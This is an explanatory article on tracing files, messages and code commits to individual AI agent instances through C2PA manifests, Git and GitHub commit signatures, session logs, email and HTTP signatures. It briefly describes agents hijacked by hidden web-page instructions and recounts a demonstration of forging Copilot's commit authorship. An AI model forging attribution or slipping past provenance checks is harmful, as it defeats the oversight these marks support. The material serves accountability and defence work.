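# Signed manifests, signed commits and watermarks as ways to trace artifacts to individual AI agents

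## What it means to trace an artifact to one agent instance

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or an email account, with little human direction between steps. Its artifacts are the files, messages and code changes it produces, which people and other agents then use. Tracing an artifact means identifying which running agent made it. Three kinds of mark might carry that information. A signed manifest records how a file was made, and the C2PA industry standard defines a format for it. A commit signature covers a change to a body of code. A statistical watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that only the holder of a secret key can test for.

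Suppose a company runs three agents, A, B and C, all using the same model from the same provider. Agent A draws a chart of quarterly sales and drafts a report around it. Agent B rewrites the second half of the report. Agent C patches the script that adds up the sales. As they work, C tells A that the script is ready, and A sends B the draft with a few numbers to include. A month later, an accountant finds a wrong figure in the second half of the report, an engineer finds that the patch is faulty, and their manager asks which agent made each mistake.

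The patch looks easy to trace, since only C had the job of changing the code. The figure is harder to trace. A may have got it wrong in the draft and B may have copied it, B may have introduced the error while rewriting, or C's patch may have made the script produce the wrong figure, which A and B then copied.

The manager has a practical reason to trace work to a single instance. Chan, Kolt and colleagues point out in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that separate instances of one system can behave differently because users told them different things, an attacker hijacked one, or one malfunctioned. If B picked up hidden instructions from a web page halfway through the job, everything B wrote afterwards needs checking, but A's chart probably doesn't.

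### Five possible answers

A mark could answer "which agent made this?" at any of five levels.

| Level | The answer in the example | Does it tell A from B? |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | The firm that supplies the model | No |
| Model version | The exact release that all three agents run on | No |
| Product or deployment | The configured service, with its instructions and tools | Only if A and B run as different products |
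| Principal | The company, or the employee who set the task | Only if A and B work for different people |
| Instance | The particular run that produced the figure | Yes |

"Made by this model" is true of work by A, B and C, and of everything the provider's other customers make with the same release. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write in *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for agents, that two deployments of the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) have the same model-level identity, even if they behave differently. So even a model-level mark that was always correct would not let the manager identify which agent made the artifact. It would only rule out other sources, such as another provider's chatbot.

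Ordinary access records often don't identify the instance either. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the firm Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, the secret strings that let a program use a service, and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right. If A, B and C share a key, the service's log identifies only the company. Chan and colleagues note that user accounts distinguish one user's agents from another's, but not agents belonging to the same user. A name in a log is even weaker evidence, because any attacker can copy it.

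For some purposes, it is enough to trace an artifact to the principal. The law article *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses "thin" identity for the link from an AI's action to a responsible human, and "thick" identity for telling the agents themselves apart. If a customer loses money over the sales report, thin identity is enough to find the company that has to pay. The manager works for that company, so she learns nothing new from it. Thick identity is closer to what she needs, but it distinguishes agents by their goals. The article would have the law treat A and B as one agent if they pursued the same goal and it made no difference to either which of them achieved it, but the manager would still want to know which one wrote the number.

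### What counts as one instance

An agent instance is one run of an AI agent, with its own context, tools and credentials. The context is the text the model works from at each step: its instructions, the conversation so far, and the results of its tool calls. Chan and colleagues use a similar definition, a user plus a history of interaction, which for a chatbot is roughly one chat session. The context, tools and credentials usually stay together, so nobody has to ask which of them matters, but in four situations they separate.

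The mildest case is a resumed session. A stops on Friday with the chart finished, and on Monday someone restarts it to write the draft. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a session is the stored history of prompts, tool calls and results, and resuming it by its ID restores the full context. Developers can also move the session file to another machine first. So on Monday the process is new, and the computer may be too, but the history is the same. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a reloaded instance keep its ID, since its earlier incidents and context still affect how it behaves. That seems right for tracing, because a misreading from Friday is still in A's context on Monday.

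The session ID alone does not reliably identify the instance, though. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, resuming a session in two terminals without making a copy interleaves messages from both in one transcript. Two simultaneous runs then share one ID, and either could have written the wrong figure.

Copying the context raises the opposite problem. A "fork" starts a new session, under a new ID, from a copy of the old one's history. Suppose the company forks A once the chart is done, and the copy writes the draft. Both now have the drawing of the chart in their history, so asking them who drew it won't help, because each would probably say it did. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that outlast any one model or server, similarly notes that two copies can hold identical memories, but only the authorised successor may resume as the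 sole continuation. Chan and colleagues treat branches as separate instances with links back to their common ancestor. By that rule, the original A made the chart and its copy made the draft, but applying the rule requires a record of where the branch happened. The folder won't show this, because forking in Anthropic's kit copies the conversation but not the file system, so both sessions can edit the same report in the same place.

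A sub-agent, a helper that an agent starts for part of its job, has its own context but shares its parent's credentials. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes each one as working in its own context window, under its own standing instructions, and returning only a summary. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that a sub-agent receives none of the parent's conversation but runs under the same credentials and, by default, on the same model. If B hands its fact-checking to a sub-agent, a signature made with B's key would not show which of the two made it. Counting the sub-agent as a separate instance is more useful, since the mistake may lie in material that B never received. The record then has to name B as the parent. Chan and colleagues propose such links so that an investigator who catches one sub-agent making scam calls can trace it to the agent, and the user, behind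 all of them.

The most disputed case is a change of model mid-task, as when B starts its rewrite on one release and finishes it on the next. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a person chatting with such a system is dealing with a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, and a thread can continue under a new model. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) defends the rival view that the individual is one model running on one conversation, so the switch brings a second individual into the same chat. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* supports continuity on engineering grounds: new reasoning machinery need not break the lineage if the agent's stored state and authority remain. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes work that distinguishes six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI self, including by weights, lineage and character, so agreement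 is probably not close.

The manager wants to know which history the wrong figure came from, and B's history continues through the model swap. It makes sense to keep B as one instance and record the model version at each step. The identifier that Chan and colleagues sketch allows for this, with one part for the system and another for the instance, and a new model changes the system part. If the newer release turns out to copy numbers badly, the company can still find the steps that release performed.

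As a working rule, an agent instance is a single line of context that only one run at a time extends. A fork or a sub-agent starts a new instance, but an agent remains the same instance after a restart or a change of model. This is a convention chosen for tracing who made what, and someone interested in blame or minds could reasonably define an instance differently.

### Hash, signature, certificate, time-stamp

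Manifests and commit signatures both rest on the same few tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short number computed from a file. A standard function such as SHA-256 computes a 256-bit hash from the chart. Changing one pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. If the company records the hash on the day A draws the chart, anyone can recompute it later to check whether the file is still identical, byte for byte, but the hash doesn't identify who made the file.

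A digital signature links a file to a private key. The signer keeps this key secret and has a matching public key that anyone may have. Software computes the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. A checker then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches the file. If it does, someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. That could be A or a server that signs for A, B and C, depending on who controls the key.

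A certificate is a short signed document in which an authority declares that a public key belongs to a named holder. How precisely a signature can identify an artifact's source depends heavily on that name. If the certificate names the provider, a valid signature traces the artifact to the provider, and stronger cryptography would not narrow that to instance A. The provider can write "instance A" into the record it signs, but then the reader has only the provider's word for that part.

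A time-stamp is a signed statement by a time-stamping service that it received a file's hash at a given time. The file therefore existed by then, though it may be much older. In the example, if a copy of A's draft containing the wrong figure was time-stamped before B's first edit, B did not introduce the error.

Chan and colleagues write that before relying on an agent's ID, a reader needs to know that it is unaltered, comes from its claimed author and belongs to the instance in question, and needs to trust that author. Signatures work well for the first two conditions. The third fails if an attacker can copy a genuine ID and attach it to another agent's work, so something must also bind the ID to the output. Cryptography cannot establish whether the author is trustworthy. Otsuka and colleagues add that credentials authenticate the container but not its content, so an agent following an attacker's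 instructions still holds a valid credential.

A statistical watermark is part of an artifact's content, a slight bias in which words the model picks, whereas a hash, signature, certificate or time-stamp is extra data about the artifact and leaves its content unchanged. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an article on the mathematics of AI-text detection, describes the difference as one of evidence: a watermark changes the distribution of texts that the model produces, while a signed record gives the checker something to examine alongside the text. If someone pastes a paragraph of the sales report into an email, the watermark therefore goes with it, but an attached manifest would stay behind. However, a test for a watermark gives a degree of statistical confidence, which is weaker evidence than a signature that either matches or doesn't.

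### What the agent did, and two ways to get it wrong

"It was B" is still an incomplete answer. An instance *generates* content when the content first appears in its output, *edits* it when it changes something it received, and *passes it on* when it copies or forwards it unchanged. If the wrong figure was already in A's draft, A generated it and B passed it on, even though B edited every sentence around it. If the script produced the figure, C generated the patch and both A and B passed the number on. Schnell describes the article's own history as a chain of human question, AI response, human judgment, AI criticism and human revision, and objects that a single label of "human" or "AI" hides that history. A single agent's name on the sales report would also hide how it was made. B saved the file last, so a mark that records only the last writer will attribute the whole document to B, including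 the chart.

Attribution can fail by not linking an artifact to the instance that made it (missed attribution) or by linking it to an instance that did not make it (false attribution). Missed attribution easily leads to false attribution. If B's rewrite destroys the mark on A's draft, nobody can connect A with the figure, and the manager may blame B because B's mark is the only one left.

A false match is usually worse than a miss. After a miss, the company knows it has three agents to check, while after a false match it checks the wrong one and stops looking. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves, so Betty, who does not care what happens to Anna, has no reason to change. Where agents act for different people, a false match also puts the blame on the wrong person. Chan and colleagues worry about false accusations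 against users who cannot show what went wrong with an ID, and they advise investigators against treating an ID as conclusive.

The reliability of a match depends on the number of candidates as well as the accuracy of the test. Schnell gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If one essay in a hundred is AI-written, 10,000 essays produce 95 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the flags are right. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% are right. The same arithmetic applies to finding one maker among many instances. If a test with those error rates is run on A, B and C, one of which made the figure, about 90% of its matches will be correct. With a hundred instances, the share falls to 16%. A company with thousands of agents would need a false match rate far below one in a thousand before it could rely on a match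 alone. Digital signatures easily achieve that rate mathematically, but they can still lead to false attributions when several agents share a key, when an ID is copied onto another agent's work, or when a valid mark names the last editor but the question was about the first.

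## Signed manifests on files and messages

The main open standard for signed manifests comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have adopted it, and its public name is Content Credentials. In the example, A's chart suits the standard best because it is a single image file that one agent made in one go.

Version 2.3 of C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, dates from December 2025. C2PA's paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) cites version 2.4, which includes a dedicated record of the AI model used to create a file.

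### Making a manifest for A's chart

Suppose the company runs its agents on a platform that adds a manifest whenever an agent saves an image. In C2PA's terms, the platform is the *claim generator*, the software that assembles the manifest. The platform's vendor is the *signer* because it holds the certificate and private key. A only draws the chart and calls the tool that saves it, so it is neither the claim generator nor the signer.

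The platform starts by writing *assertions*, which are labelled statements about the file. Every standard manifest needs a list of actions, and the first action must be `c2pa.created` for a new file or `c2pa.opened` for a change to an existing one. The entry for A's chart might look like this:

```
"action": "c2pa.created",
"when": "2026-09-04T10:12:00Z",
"softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Agent Platform", "version": "3.1" },
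"digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia",
"parameters": { "com.example.instanceId": "A" }
```

Despite its name, `softwareAgent` identifies a tool and its version. The International Press Telecommunications Council maintains the list of values for `digitalSourceType`, and this one means that a trained model made the whole file without directly using existing media. A photograph that a model had retouched would get a different value. The company added the last line itself. C2PA allows custom fields whose names begin with the owner's internet domain, and these fields are among the few places where "A" could appear.

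An AI-disclosure assertion in version 2.4 must give the model's type and may give its name, an identifier and the degree of human oversight. Since A, B and C all use the same model, the model fields would be identical for all three.

The manifest also lists the chart's ingredients, the earlier files that went into it. C2PA classes each ingredient as a parent (which the tool opened and altered), a component (which it placed inside the new file) or an input (which it fed to a model). The sales data and the prompt that A received would both be inputs. The platform can store the prompt's full text in the manifest, along with settings such as the random seed. This record could be more useful to the manager than a name, because if the manifest includes the output of C's script, she can check whether the figure was already wrong before A saw it. But C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data,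 and the company might not want to include its instructions with every chart it sends out.

The platform then computes the hard binding, a hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file. For a PNG image, it hashes the file section by section and skips the section with the manifest, because the manifest cannot contain its own hash.

All of this goes into the *claim*, a list of the assertions with a hash of each. The claim also has a field called `instanceID`, which identifies a version of the file, not a running agent. The platform has to sort the assertions into *created* assertions, which are the signer's own statements, and *gathered* assertions, which came from elsewhere in the workflow, such as a caption that a person typed. C2PA does not attribute gathered assertions to the signer.

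Finally, the platform signs the claim with the vendor's private key. The signature also covers the assertions and the chart, because the claim contains the assertions' hashes and one assertion contains the chart's hash. The certificate is in X.509, the format that secure websites also use, because C2PA prefers established standards to new ones (C2PA, 2025). A time-stamping service can then confirm that the signature existed by a certain time. This is better evidence than the `when` field, which contains only the time reported by the platform itself, and it lets a reader check years later that the certificate was valid when the platform signed the claim. The platform can embed the finished manifest in the image or keep it in a separate "sidecar" file.

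### Checking the manifest

A month later, the accountant opens the chart in a program that validates manifests. The file may contain several, one for each tool that changed it. The program begins with the latest, which C2PA calls the active manifest, because its hard binding is the one that should match the file as it is now. The checks are roughly these:

1. Does the signature match the claim, and was the certificate valid and unrevoked when the vendor signed?
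2. Does each assertion still have the hash that the claim gives for it? If someone has changed "A" to "B" in the list of actions, this check fails.
3. Does the chart still have the hash in the hard binding? If someone has changed a pixel, this one fails.
4. Do the manifests of the ingredients pass their own checks? An ingredient without a manifest does not cause a failure, and the program just records that its provenance is unknown.
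5. Does the certificate come from an authority on a trust list?

The trust list matters because a forger can set up a certificate authority and produce a correctly signed manifest in the vendor's name. Trust Over IP (2024), a group that works on digital identity, distinguishes a *well-formed* manifest, which is intact and correctly signed, from a *trusted* one, whose signer is also on the reader's trust list. C2PA's default list covers authorities that issue certificates to makers of hardware and software. A company can configure its own validators with an additional list, so it could run an internal authority for its agents, but outsiders would have no reason to trust that authority.

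### Where an instance's name could go

Most of the fields that look as if they might identify A have another purpose.

| Field | What it normally identifies | Could it identify A? |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate subject | The signer, usually a vendor | Only if A has its own certificate |
| `claim_generator_info` | The software that made the claim | Yes, in a custom field |
| `softwareAgent` | The tool that performed an action | Yes, in a custom field |
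| Action parameters | Details of the action | Yes, in a custom field |
| AI disclosure | The model | No |
| `instanceID` | A version of the file | No |
| Manifest identifier | The manifest itself | Indirectly, through a log |
| CAWG identity assertion | A person or other actor with a credential | Possibly |

The `softwareAgent` entry used to be plain text, but it now has the same structure as the claim generator's information, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* explains. C2PA permits extra fields in that structure, which makes the custom field possible. However, only people who know the company's convention will know what the field means. C2PA asks validators to tolerate data they don't recognise, so another firm's program would probably accept the manifest without interpreting "instance A".

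How the platform learned the name also matters. If it asks the agent and copies the answer, the information came from another component, so it belongs in a gathered assertion and the vendor doesn't vouch for it. If the platform takes the session ID from its own records, it can put the ID in a created assertion, which C2PA attributes to the signer. The second method is much safer because an attacker who has hijacked A through hidden instructions can make it give any name, but would also have to break into the platform to change the session ID.

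The company can also identify the agent without putting a name in the file. Every manifest has a unique random identifier. If the platform logs which session requested which manifest, the company can look up the chart's identifier and find A, while an outsider who reads the identifier learns nothing about the company's agents. This may be the most practical option for the manager's purpose, although it works only while the company keeps the log and only for people with access to it.

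### The identity assertion

C2PA moved away from identifying people in version 2.0 (January 2024), which removed the `actors` field from actions and references to identified humans from assertion metadata. The signature remains central, and it belongs to whoever made the tool.

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) fills the gap with an add-on, *Identity Assertion* (2024), which lets the holder of a credential prove control of a digital identity and document a named actor's role in the file's history. A photographer can use it to add their name to a picture signed with a camera maker's certificate. According to Trust Over IP, CAWG created the new design because the field for creative works in C2PA's early versions did not bind an identity securely to the content, and C2PA deprecated it. A CAWG draft of October 2024 added "identity claims aggregation", in which one party collects several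 proofs of someone's identity and vouches for them together.

The wording allows the named actor to be an AI agent. C2PA's glossary includes software among the actors in a workflow, and CAWG's definition requires a credential holder but not a human one. But A would need its own credential, which its forks and sub-agents could not use. If the employee who set the task signs with her credential, the assertion identifies only the principal.

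### What a valid manifest proves

If the accountant's program reports that the manifest is valid and trusted, she knows someone with access to the vendor's private key signed these statements about exactly these bytes. With a trusted timestamp, she also knows they did so by a certain date.

She doesn't know whether the statements are true. If A misread 1.4 million as 4.1 million, the platform would still sign the incorrect chart. If a bug in the platform attached A's session ID to B's file, the signature would still be valid. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is "good" or "bad", and limit validation to checking whether the assertions are well formed, untampered with and associated with the file.

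The hash can protect statements that the signer has not vouched for. A photograph's ordinary metadata may include a GPS location, and the hard binding may cover that metadata, so nobody can change the location without breaking the hash. But C2PA holds the signer responsible for the location only if the signer repeats it in a created assertion. Similarly, if A had typed "drawn by agent A" into the chart's title, the hash would protect those words, but the vendor would not have vouched for them.

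She also doesn't know whether the record is complete. Version 2.3 recommends that each list of actions declare whether it includes every action, which implies that some don't. When a file becomes an ingredient in another, a later tool may also remove some of the earlier assertions. C2PA calls this redaction and requires a record of what kind of information was removed. It forbids redacting the list of actions or the hard binding, so a custom field with A's session ID would be safer in the list of actions than in a separate assertion, which a later tool may delete.

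Some researchers think that these limits and technical weaknesses rule out serious uses for now. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which summarises a longer technical study, advises against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence, because it may mislead people who trust it too early. C2PA maintains that version 2.1 addressed all publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, but that version came out in September 2024, a year and a half before the criticism. The researchers' advice would cover a sales chart in a report to shareholders. Relying on a manifest is less risky in the manager's internal inquiry, since she can compare it with the platform's logs.

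### Plain text

If the sales report is a Word file or a PDF, the platform can embed a manifest much as it does for the chart. In a PDF, the manifest can also record which paragraphs an action affected. Plain text is harder because a chat message or text file contains only characters, with no separate place for a manifest.

Version 2.3 added a method that hides the manifest in the text as invisible characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 *variation selectors*, invisible characters that normally adjust the look of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so a program can encode each byte of the manifest as one variation selector. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* puts these characters at the end of the text. A 10-kilobyte manifest would add about 10,000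 invisible characters to a message that might have only fifty visible ones.

Someone who copies the whole message copies the manifest too, but the hard binding is still a hash of the text. If the accountant copies only the first paragraph of a longer note, she leaves out the manifest, which is at the end. If she copies only the last paragraph, she may include the manifest, but the hash will no longer match. Joining two signed notes also causes an error, because Encypher's validator rejects a text with more than one manifest. The method therefore works for a complete, unaltered message. For an excerpt, it can at best point to a longer original that the reader would have to find.

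C2PA, too, seems to regard this as a fallback. According to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library for the method, the specification reserves it for cases where no other embedding is feasible. In January, Constable and Hadley (2026) brought the scheme to the Unicode Technical Committee for discussion in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*. They made no recommendation and wrote that they had only recently learned of the scheme.

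Structured text has better options. For source code, the *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1* library writes the manifest, or a link to it, as a visible block inside a comment, between lines that mark its start and end. C's script could carry such a block. A web page can include the manifest or a link to it in its header. However, each of these marks covers a whole file, and C's contribution was a change to a file that others had written.

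The company can also keep the manifest separate from the text, in a sidecar file or a searchable store. The note then stays clean, but a reader needs a way to find the manifest from the text. A reader with an exact copy of the note can find it by the note's hash, but if the copy has been altered, the reader has to rely on a soft binding, such as a watermark or a fingerprint of the content.

### Signatures on messages in transit

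When A sends B the draft with a few numbers, the message may already have another kind of signature that protects it in transit.

For email, the usual method is DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sending server hashes the body, signs that hash together with chosen headers, and adds the signature in another header. The receiving server looks up the sender's public key in the domain's public records and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the company's domain took responsibility for the message and that the signed parts arrived unchanged. It doesn't distinguish A from B if both send through the company's server. The 2011 DKIM standard, RFC 6376, has an optional field for an "agent or user identifier". The field predates today's AI agents, but a company could put an instance ID there. The standard lets the domain decide what the field means, so an outsider can't tell what,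 if anything, the company checked before filling it in.

Agents that call each other over the web can sign their requests using RFC 9421, *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024). The sender chooses which parts of a request to sign and can name the key. If A had a key that no other agent could use, B would know that the request came from A. The signature covers the body only if the sender includes a hash of it among the signed parts, so a careless setup can sign the address but leave the sales figures in the body unprotected.

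These signatures apply to the message as sent. If B reads a number in A's email and types it into the report, the signature doesn't go with it. Pasting A's whole paragraph wouldn't help, because the signature is in the headers and covers the complete body. But if the company has kept the original message with its headers, the manager can use it, much like a time-stamped copy of A's draft, to check whether the wrong figure was there before B's rewrite.

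### What current products put in their manifests

Claude's signed manifests contain far less information than C2PA allows. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude attaches a manifest when it generates a supported type of file, such as a PNG or JPEG image. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free tool for reading the manifest and explains that a match means Claude "may have made or processed" the file. The manifest doesn't establish who authored the content and contains no information that identifies the user.

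If A, B and C all ran on Claude, a credential on the chart would therefore suggest that Claude had handled it, but wouldn't distinguish between the three agents. Nor would it show that an agent drew the chart, because a person might have made it and asked Claude to convert the file. A missing credential would also prove little, because Anthropic adds credentials where a platform offers Claude's own file-generation features. If A wrote a plotting script and the company's computer ran it, the image would probably have none.

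OpenAI's service for checking files is similar. The sample result in OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives the issuer of an image's manifest as "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and its state as "trusted". This clearly identifies the provider, but it would be the same for every customer.

In May 2026, Digimarc, a company known for digital watermarks, announced a service meant to verify the agent itself. Help Net Security's *Digimarc adds provenance, audit, and verification controls for AI agent workflows* describes a server that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI systems to call outside tools. An agent can ask the server to add a C2PA manifest to a file, verify someone else's manifest, or retrieve a log. Digimarc says it will issue a seal only if the agent's identity, the file's integrity and the timing of the request all meet set criteria. In the example, a program that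 only claimed to be A should get no seal.

This account comes from the vendor, which was launching the product with a small group of early partners. The announcement does not explain how the server establishes an agent's identity, or whether "agent" means a single run, a configured product or a customer's account. It also does not specify whether the identity appears in the finished manifest or only in Digimarc's log. If A, B and C connected with the same login, and the server checked only the login, each could get a valid seal for the chart.

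## Signed commits for code changes

C changed a few lines of the sales script, which other people had written. Programmers usually record changes like this in Git, a program that stores a project's history as a series of *commits*. Each commit records the state of the project after one change, with a name, a date and a short message. Whoever makes a commit can also sign it.

### What a commit contains

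C's commit might look like this, with the hashes and the signature cut short:

```
tree 9f3a...
parent 51c0...
author Agent C <agent-c@example.com> 1788514200 +0000
committer Agent C <agent-c@example.com> 1788514200 +0000
gpgsig -----BEGIN SSH SIGNATURE----- ...

Correct the quarterly totals
```

The *tree* line is a hash that depends on all the project's files after the change. The *parent* is the hash of the previous commit. The author is whoever wrote the change, and the committer is whoever entered it into the repository, the project's store of files and history. The two differ when, for example, a maintainer enters a patch that someone else sent by email. The long number is the time, in seconds since the start of 1970.

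To show the engineer what commit C changed, Git compares C's tree with its parent's tree and displays the difference, because the commit doesn't store the patch.

To sign a commit, Git passes the commit object to an external program and adds the resulting signature to the commit as the `gpgsig` header. The signature covers the tree, the parent, the author and committer names and dates, and the message. It also protects every file and the whole earlier history, because the tree and parent hashes depend on them. C's signature would cover thousands of lines that C never touched, so the engineer still has to compare the commit with its parent to see what C contributed.

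Git's hashes are weaker than the ones in a C2PA manifest. By default, Git still uses SHA-1, an older hash function. Since 2017, researchers have been able to construct two files with the same SHA-1 hash, although nobody can yet construct a file that has the same hash as an existing one. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) puts the release of Git 3.0 in spring 2027 and lists SHA-256 among its main changes.

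Git doesn't check the author line. It takes the name and address from the computer's settings or from the command itself, so A, B or any employee could type this:

```
git commit --author="Agent C <agent-c@example.com>"
```

The committer and the dates are just as easy to set. In the sample commit in Git's manual, the author is "A U Thor", the committer is "C O Mitter" and the signature belongs to "Eris Discordia". Git reports a good signature but warns that nothing indicates the key belongs to its named owner. If the engineer finds C's name on an unsigned commit, she knows only that someone typed it. A signature would show her that someone with access to a certain key made the commit, but she would need another source to find out whose key it is.

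In June 2025, a blogger showed how easy it is to forge a commit by Copilot, the AI assistant of the code-hosting site GitHub. As safnet's *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* describes, the blogger gave Copilot's coding agent a task, found the agent's name and email address in the project's history, and put them on a new commit. In the list of proposed changes, the commit looked like Copilot's work, except that it lacked the green "Verified" label that GitHub gives to commits with a valid signature.

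Copilot's agent couldn't sign its commits at the time, so its real commits lacked the label too, and a missing label didn't help anyone spot the fake. The blogger had to switch off the project's rule requiring signatures before accepting the agent's real commits.

### What GitHub's "Verified" label checks

GitHub labels a commit "Verified" if it can match the commit's signature to a key or certificate that it recognises. GitHub's *About commit signature verification* describes GPG, SSH and S/MIME signatures. For GPG and SSH, GitHub looks for a public key that a user has added to their account. For S/MIME, it checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the list that Mozilla's browsers use. If the check fails, GitHub labels the commit "Unverified". An unsigned commit normally gets no label.

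The "Verified" label doesn't confirm that the listed author wrote the commit. An employee could enter Copilot as the author, sign with her own key and probably still get the label, so the engineer should check whose key signed the commit. GitHub users can turn on a stricter setting, called vigilant mode, for commits in their own name. If someone else then signs a commit that lists this user as its author, GitHub shows "Partially verified", because the signature doesn't establish that the author consented. Unsigned commits in the user's name appear as "Unverified".

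GitHub also signs some commits itself. When a person edits a file on the website, GitHub signs the commit with its own key, and the person's login is the evidence of who made the edit. GitHub can also sign commits for bots (automated accounts), but only if the bot has logged in as itself and has not supplied a custom author or committer. This rule prevents the blogger's trick in bot commits signed this way.

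GitHub stores the result of its first successful check and never repeats the check. The label therefore remains if an employee leaves or the company revokes a key, which helps a manager investigating an old patch. However, a forged commit also keeps its label if a thief pushed it before the company revoked the stolen key. The stored record includes the time of the check, so the manager can at least see whether it came after the theft.

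Users must log in to GitHub to *push* a commit, meaning to upload it there. In October 2026, GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) announced that the site now keeps a lasting record of which account pushed each commit. A project can also block a push if the committer's address doesn't belong to the pushing account. The record would have exposed the 2025 fake by showing the blogger's account next to Copilot's name. The blocking rule might have missed it, because the rule checks the committer's address and the blogger had forged the author. Neither the record nor the rule would separate A, B and C if all three pushed through one account.

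### Commits from Copilot's cloud agent

GitHub now calls its coding agent Copilot cloud agent. It runs on GitHub's servers and works on a task without supervision until it has a change to propose. If C were such an agent, its commit message might end like this:

```
Correct the quarterly totals

Co-authored-by: Employee <employee@example.com>
Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session log)
```

The last two lines are *commit trailers*, which are "Name: value" lines at the end of a message. GitHub added the second in March 2026. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* explains that Copilot is the author of each commit and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. It also says that the new trailer links to a log of the session that produced the change. In April, GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* announced that the agent signs every commit, which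 also lets it work in projects that require signatures.

Each of these parts traces the patch to a different level:

| Part of the commit | What it identifies | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Copilot | Product |
| `Co-authored-by` | The person who gave the task | Principal |
| Signature | GitHub's agent service | Product |
| `Agent-Logs-Url` | The session | Instance |

GitHub says the signature gives confidence that "the commit was genuinely made by the agent", where "the agent" means the service that all of GitHub's customers use. If the company had two Copilot sessions working on the sales script, both would produce validly signed commits, and only the trailers would distinguish them. The announcement doesn't name the signing key, but the service around the model probably does the signing, because GitHub doesn't let the agent run Git commands directly. This would be similar to how the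 platform signed the manifest for A's chart.

The signature still helps trace the instance because it covers the commit message, which includes the session link. If someone edits the trailer of C's commit to point to another session, the signature no longer matches. Commits from the weeks between the two announcements probably have a link but no signature protecting it, and anyone could have copied such a link into their own commit. With both the link and the signature, the manager can trace the faulty patch to a single session, which Claude's and OpenAI's manifests don't allow.

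She is relying on GitHub to have entered the right link, though. Like the session ID in A's manifest, the link is safer if the service takes it from its own records than if the model writes it. GitHub hasn't said where the link comes from, but the agent's limited access to Git suggests that the service adds it.

The person named in the co-author line may not have written any of the code or even started the session that produced it. Copilot can also run as an automation, on a schedule or in response to an event, and GitHub then attributes the work to whoever created the automation, perhaps months earlier. GitHub uses this link to a person to prevent someone who asks Copilot for a change from approving it.

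Since April, a missing signature has also been informative. A recent commit in Copilot's name without a "Verified" label is suspicious but not necessarily fake, because some routine operations, such as rebasing, replace a signed commit with an unsigned copy. A forger can also set the date to 2025, when Copilot's real commits were unsigned, but this works only if the history fits. If a commit dated 2025 has a parent dated this summer, either its date is false or a later operation changed the commit.

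### Who keeps the session log

The link's usefulness depends on what the log records. GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* describes a log that shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used to understand the code, make changes and check them. From this log, the manager could see what the employee asked C to do and whether C tested its patch. A session keeps its history when it continues after a follow-up prompt or a move to another device, so it fits fairly well with the working definition of an instance as a single line of context.

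GitHub keeps the log for the life of the account, according to *Demystifying GitHub Copilot Security Controls* (jorgebalderas, 2025), a Microsoft employee's post on the company's developer blog. GitHub (2026) confirmed this in August when it extended the same period to Copilot chats on its website, which it had previously kept for 28 days. Users can archive a cloud session but can't delete it, so an employee who regrets her instructions to C can't remove them from the record.

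According to GitHub, anyone with access to the repository can read the session by default, and administrators can also see the logs. An outsider who receives a copy of the company's private code would find the link in the commit but couldn't open it. She could tell from the trailer that GitHub recorded some session, and two commits with the same link would presumably come from the same one.

GitHub calls the link permanent, but it depends on the account and on GitHub. If the company moves its code to another host, the commits and their signatures move too, but the logs stay on GitHub. The signature covers the log's address but not a hash of its text, so the manager has to trust that GitHub has kept the log unchanged.

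A company can reduce this dependence by keeping its own copy. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feature, for large customers that manage their employees' accounts, that sends prompts, responses and tool calls to a system the customer chooses as the agents work. The customer can also request past records, but only from the last 48 hours. In the example, a month has passed, so the manager would have the copy only if someone had switched on the stream before C started. GitHub also advises companies to match the session ID, `agent_session_id`, across events in their security logs, which would connect C's patch with C's other actions.

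### Agents on a developer's own machine

Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor can also run on a developer's computer. If an agent there uses the ordinary `git commit` command, Git applies the existing settings, including the developer's name and email address. If she has configured Git to sign every commit from that computer, which takes one line, Git signs the agent's commits with her key, provided that the key is available without her typing a password or touching a device.

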